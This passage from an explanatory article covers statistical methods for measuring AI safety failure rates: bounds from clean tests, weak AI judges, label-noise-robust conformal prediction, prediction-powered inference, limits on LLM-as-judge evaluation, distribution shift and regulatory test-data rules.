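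For 3,000 outputs, the bound is 0.1%, so a service that gives a million answers a day could still produce 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, experts would have to check three million outputs without finding a failure. At one minute each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one person working full time. Random testing may therefore be unable to rule out failure rates that are far too high for a rare but severe harm.

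Testing takes much less work when you know where to look. If the chemist writes 300 mixing requests and the filter blocks them all, the upper bound on the filter's failure rate for requests of that kind is 1%, provided real ones resemble hers.

The calculation also assumes that the experts recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only 60%, finding none gives a bound of about 5/n instead of 3/n. If they never recognise one kind of failure, clean results give no bound on its rate, however many there are.

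### A weak checker that passes an unsafe system

An AI judge can check far more outputs than experts can, but its mistakes change the measured failure rate. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 2% of test prompts and the company's limit is 1.8%, so the chatbot should fail the test. The company uses a weak checker that catches 60% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe ones. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the standard formula for the rate that such a checker reports:

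reported rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that the checker catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it flags. The reported rate is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.005, or 1.69%. With 100,000 checks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.61% to 1.77%. The interval lies below 1.8%, so the chatbot passes.

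If the checker caught only 30% of failures, the same report would mean a true failure rate of about 4%. The table shows both cases for 100,000 answers.

| | Checker catches 60% | Checker catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 2,000 | 4,034 |
| Dangerous answers flagged | 1,200 | 1,210 |
| Safe answers flagged | 490 | 480 |
| Total flagged | 1,690 | 1,690 |

The company sees only the last row. Ten million checks would narrow the interval to between 1.68% and 1.70%, but would bring it no closer to 2% or 4%. The company doesn't know the checker's error rates, and it can't learn them by collecting more of the checker's labels.

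Feng and colleagues therefore have people label a small random sample, run the checker on the same sample and estimate its TPR and FPR. Their test then calculates the failure rate the checker would report for a system exactly at the limit. For a true rate of 1.8%, this is 0.018 × 0.60 + 0.982 × 0.005, or 1.57%. The chatbot's reported rate of 1.69% is higher, so it correctly fails. In practice, the test lowers the 1.57% threshold further to allow for errors in the estimated TPR and FPR. This keeps the chance of passing a system whose true rate is at or above the limit to about 5%. The test behaved as intended in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers.

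The allowance can be large. Suppose a better chatbot has a true failure rate of 1% and people label 1,000 of its answers. Only about ten of those answers will be failures, which is too few for a good estimate of the checker's TPR. This company would be more likely to pass its safe chatbot if it used the 1,000 human labels alone, according to Feng and colleagues' condition for when a checker helps. Their test uses human labels only to measure the checker, so it ignores the number of failures people found, which is direct evidence of the chatbot's failure rate.

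A more accurate checker reverses this result. Feng and colleagues also found that knowing the checker's error rates exactly would make the test considerably more powerful than any practical method they tried. They warn that their approximations may become inaccurate when failures are rare. Picking the checker that looks best on the human-labelled sample would make the test too lenient, so a company should choose its checker on separate data.

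### When errors in the calibration labels are harmless

Errors in calibration labels often make a system more cautious than necessary. Most research on this concerns conformal prediction, a special case of conformal risk control in which a model outputs a set of possible labels. The calibration data determine how large these sets must be to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called the coverage.

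In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of label noise using 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They treated the majority label as the truth and calibrated with a single annotator's labels, which differed from the majority label on about 5% of images. The prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, above the 90% target. The annotator's mistakes made the model look less accurate than it was, so the procedure produced larger sets.

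The kind of label error matters more than the number. In simulations with ten classes, Einbinder and colleagues changed 5% of the labels. Replacing them with random labels raised coverage to about 94% for an ideal classifier, but relabelling examples of the rarest class as the most common one lowered coverage below the target. They note that this can happen in medicine, where annotators may mark a rare abnormal case as normal. They also prove that for any type of label error, some way of scoring the labels leads to lower coverage than correct labels would give.

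Both effects can occur in the filter's calibration set of dangerous requests. If annotators mistakenly include harmless requests, these will get low danger scores and count as misses, so the rule will set a more cautious threshold. If annotators leave out dangerous requests that look harmless, as they do with the mixing requests, the rule will count too few misses and set a threshold that is too permissive.

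*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to other losses, including the share of true cases that a model misses. It again finds that risk control is conservative if the errors spread the labels out, but errors that consistently go in one direction can violate this condition.

### Corrections for known label errors

If the company knows how its labels go wrong, it can correct the calibration. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, start with the simplest case, in which a random label replaces the true one with probability ε. For any threshold, they estimate the true coverage as

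clean coverage = (noisy coverage − ε × random coverage) / (1 − ε)

Noisy coverage is the share of the faulty labels that fall inside the model's sets. Random coverage is the average share of all classes that a set contains. Suppose ε is 10%, noisy coverage is 82% and each set contains a tenth of the classes on average. Clean coverage is then (0.82 − 0.01)/0.9, or 90%. Without the correction, the company would believe its coverage was only 82% and make the sets unnecessarily large.

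Because these quantities are estimates, the guarantee requires a margin. With 10,000 calibration examples and ε at 10%, the company would have to aim about 1.8 percentage points above its target to be 95% sure of reaching it. Penso and colleagues found this margin larger than necessary in practice, but it does not grow with the number of classes, as earlier margins did.

Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, allow label error rates to differ between classes. Their method needs a table of the probability of each true label given each observed label, or a range for the values derived from that table. It can then guarantee coverage for each class separately. Companies sometimes know the error process exactly, for instance when they have randomly altered labels to protect privacy.

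Both corrections assume that labeling errors depend only on the true label. This assumption fails if annotators understand stolen cards but not garden chemistry. They might mislabel only 1% of dangerous requests, but that 1% would include every request about mixing chemicals. A correction based on the average error rate would treat the mislabeled requests as a random sample of all dangerous requests.

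A more general correction assumes only a limit on the total size of the errors. If at most 5% of labels are wrong, a company that wants 90% coverage can aim for 95%. Einbinder and colleagues doubt that this is very useful, because the total size of the errors is hard to estimate. The correction also can't guarantee a failure rate lower than the label error rate, so if 2% of labels may be wrong, no stricter target can guarantee a failure rate below 1%.

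### Estimating risk from three independent views

Under stronger assumptions, developers can estimate risk with no labels. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) assumes that each input divides into three parts, or views, that are independent once the true label is known. The method uses the same idea as calculating labelling rules' accuracy from how often they agree, but it also works with more than two classes and with losses that measure a model's confidence.

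In the simplest version, a separate classifier predicts the label from each view. The probability that the three classifiers predict a, b and c is

P(a, b, c) = Σⱼ πⱼ P₁(a | j) P₂(b | j) P₃(c | j)

where πⱼ is the frequency of true label j and P₁(a | j) is the probability that the first classifier predicts a when the truth is j. Developers can measure the left side on unlabelled data and solve for the unknowns on the right, which give each classifier's error rates.

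The method needs three views to get as many observed quantities as unknowns. With two classes, three classifiers can give eight combinations of answers, which provide seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: two error rates for each classifier and one number for how common the classes are. Two classifiers provide only three frequencies for five unknowns.

Steinhardt and Liang's method doesn't assume that the new data resemble the training data. They tested it on handwritten digits, building each image from three pictures of the same digit so that the three views were independent. They then dimmed the images by varying amounts. With 10,000 unlabelled test images, the method accurately estimated the error of a model trained on undimmed ones.

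Outside such artificial data, the method can break down in several ways:

- The views may depend on one another. Steinhardt and Liang call this their most restrictive assumption and leave open how much dependence the method could tolerate. Even two ways of writing the digit 4 can make the views' errors move together, though a more complicated version can allow for such subtypes under further conditions.
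- The classes may swap meanings, which unlabelled data can't reveal. The method therefore reports the lowest risk under any matching of the names, which is correct only if the model is already roughly right.
- A class may be very rare, so the method needs a large sample before it sees enough examples to estimate their risk.
- The views may contain little or no information about the label. In the extreme case, the true labels could be anything, and no amount of data would reveal the risk.

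For the filter, the views might be the wording of a request, the user's earlier requests and the user's reply to the answer. A gardener who asks about the two products may be polite, have an innocent history and say thank you. All three views then suggest that the request is harmless, and under the method their agreement counts as a sign of low risk.

### Correcting model labels with a few trusted ones

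A small random sample of trusted labels removes the need for independent views. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine such a sample with a large number of model predictions. The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the model, so a poor model makes the interval wider but not wrong. For a failure rate, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

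where s̃ is the model's label, s is the trusted label, and each is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The first part is the model's average over N examples without trusted labels. The second part is the average difference between trusted and model labels on n other examples that have both.

The weak checker flagged 1.69% of 100,000 answers. Suppose experts also label 1,000 answers and find 20 failures. The checker catches 12 of these and wrongly flags five safe answers, so it flags 17 in total. The correction is (20 − 17)/1,000, or 0.3 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 1.99%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.3% to 2.7%, compared with 1.1% to 2.9% for the expert labels alone. Because the interval includes 1.8%, the company can't yet tell whether the chatbot meets the 1.8% limit.

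Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample. The variance of the estimate is

Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n

With N at 100,000, the first term is already tiny. More model labels can't reduce the second term, which depends on how often the checker and the experts disagree and on the number of expert labels.

If the checker is poor enough, this estimate can be less precise than one based on the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much weight the checker's labels get, down to none if they are useless. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7. With that weight, the estimate using 1,000 expert labels is about as precise as one using 1,700 expert labels without the checker.

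### How many trusted labels an AI judge can save

Companies often want to evaluate a new model with an older one, because the newest models are the hardest for people to assess. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what this can save. If the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, no unbiased method can make n trusted labels worth more than 2n. This holds however many labels the judge provides. (An unbiased method is one whose estimates are right on average.)

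The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the trusted ones. The best possible multiplier is

1/(1 − ρ²)

1,000 trusted labels are worth at most 1,333 with a correlation of 0.5, and at most about 5,300 with a correlation of 0.9. Dorner and colleagues show that the squared correlation can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so such a judge can at most double the effective number of trusted labels.

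High agreement with people does not imply a high correlation. If a chatbot is safe 98% of the time, a judge that approves everything agrees with people on 98% of answers but does not reduce the number of human labels needed. High agreement also does not rule out bias. A judge can agree with people on 90% of answers from each of two models while overrating one model by 10 percentage points and underrating the other by 10. It could then rank the models in the wrong order even if their true scores were almost 20 points apart.

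Dorner and colleagues found this problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they scored the ten best models against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, the ranking changed greatly. On both MMLU and a test of chatbot answers, the multiplier stayed below two, often far below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the multiplier, but it was still below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

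The models in these experiments are now old, but the theorem also applies to newer ones. It doesn't apply when checking is much easier than doing the task, such as when developers can run a program against tests. It also doesn't apply when a company uses a much stronger model to evaluate a small, cheap one. In both situations, an accurate judge can save many more labels.

The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so another option is to accept a small bias in return for less random error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's TPR and FPR together, choosing the values that best explain both the human labels and the judge's. They also restrict both rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. For example, if the judge caught 12 of 20 known failures, its estimated TPR would have to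 lie between roughly 47% and 71%. The range narrows as people label more failures.

This approach reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all examples alike. A version that groups examples by the judge's confidence and estimates the judge's error rates separately in each group did up to about 30% better than the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

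These methods are more useful for estimating a failure rate than for guaranteeing a limit on it. The ranges are 75% intervals, so the true TPR will often lie outside them. Squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but underestimating the failure rate is usually much worse for a safety decision.

### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees apply only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose the company calibrates its filter to miss at most 2% of dangerous requests, but the filter misses every mixing request. If people then share the recipe online and mixing requests grow to half of all dangerous requests, the filter's miss rate will rise to at least 50%. Its miss rate on the old calibration set will still be below 2%, because the filter has not changed.

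"Conformal Risk Control", by Angelopoulos and colleagues, gives a correction for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the right label for each input stays the same. It weights each calibration example by how much more common such inputs have become. The company can estimate these weights without new danger labels by training a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. If mixing requests rise from 1% to 50% of dangerous requests, each one in the calibration set gets 50 times its original weight.

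A calibration set of 999 dangerous requests would contain only about ten mixing requests, so half of the calculation would depend on ten labels. If the set contained none, there would be nothing to reweight. The method also fails if the labels themselves change, for instance because a manufacturer alters one of the products and makes the mixture dangerous for the first time.

For other shifts, how far the limit on the failure rate can rise depends on the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new data. If the calibration examples are independent of the new one, a distance of 0.03 can raise a 2% limit to 5%. But the distance includes changes in the labels, so the company can't measure it from unlabelled requests.

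A checker can also become less accurate when the system it checks changes. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can differ greatly from one evaluated model to another. Suppose a new version of the chatbot makes more subtle mistakes, and the checker's TPR drops from 60% to 30% while the true failure rate doubles. The reported rate would stay close to 1.69%, and the company might conclude that nothing had changed. To detect this, people would have to label some of the new version's answers.

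### Legal requirements for test data

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems used in hiring. Under Article 10, test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. The article covers labelling as part of data management and requires providers to identify gaps in their data. Under Article 9, providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance.

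The Act does not set a general maximum failure rate or a minimum number of test labels, and it does not require people to supply the labels, so a provider could use an AI judge. But if the judge missed 40% of failures and nobody had measured this, the provider would find it hard to argue that its test labels were as free of errors as possible. The provider would have a much stronger case if it used a sample of trusted labels and a correction such as prediction-powered inference.

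Medical regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint, nonbinding principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021. The principles recommend keeping test data independent of training data, using the best available methods to establish the correct answers, and understanding those methods' limits. For chest X-rays, labels that a program extracts from written reports would be difficult to defend as the best available when radiologists can examine the images.

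Neither document specifies which rare cases a provider should test. A provider could assemble a representative set of X-rays with expert labels and still report only average performance on collapsed lungs. It would discover that its system misses collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains only if it thought to check those patients separately.
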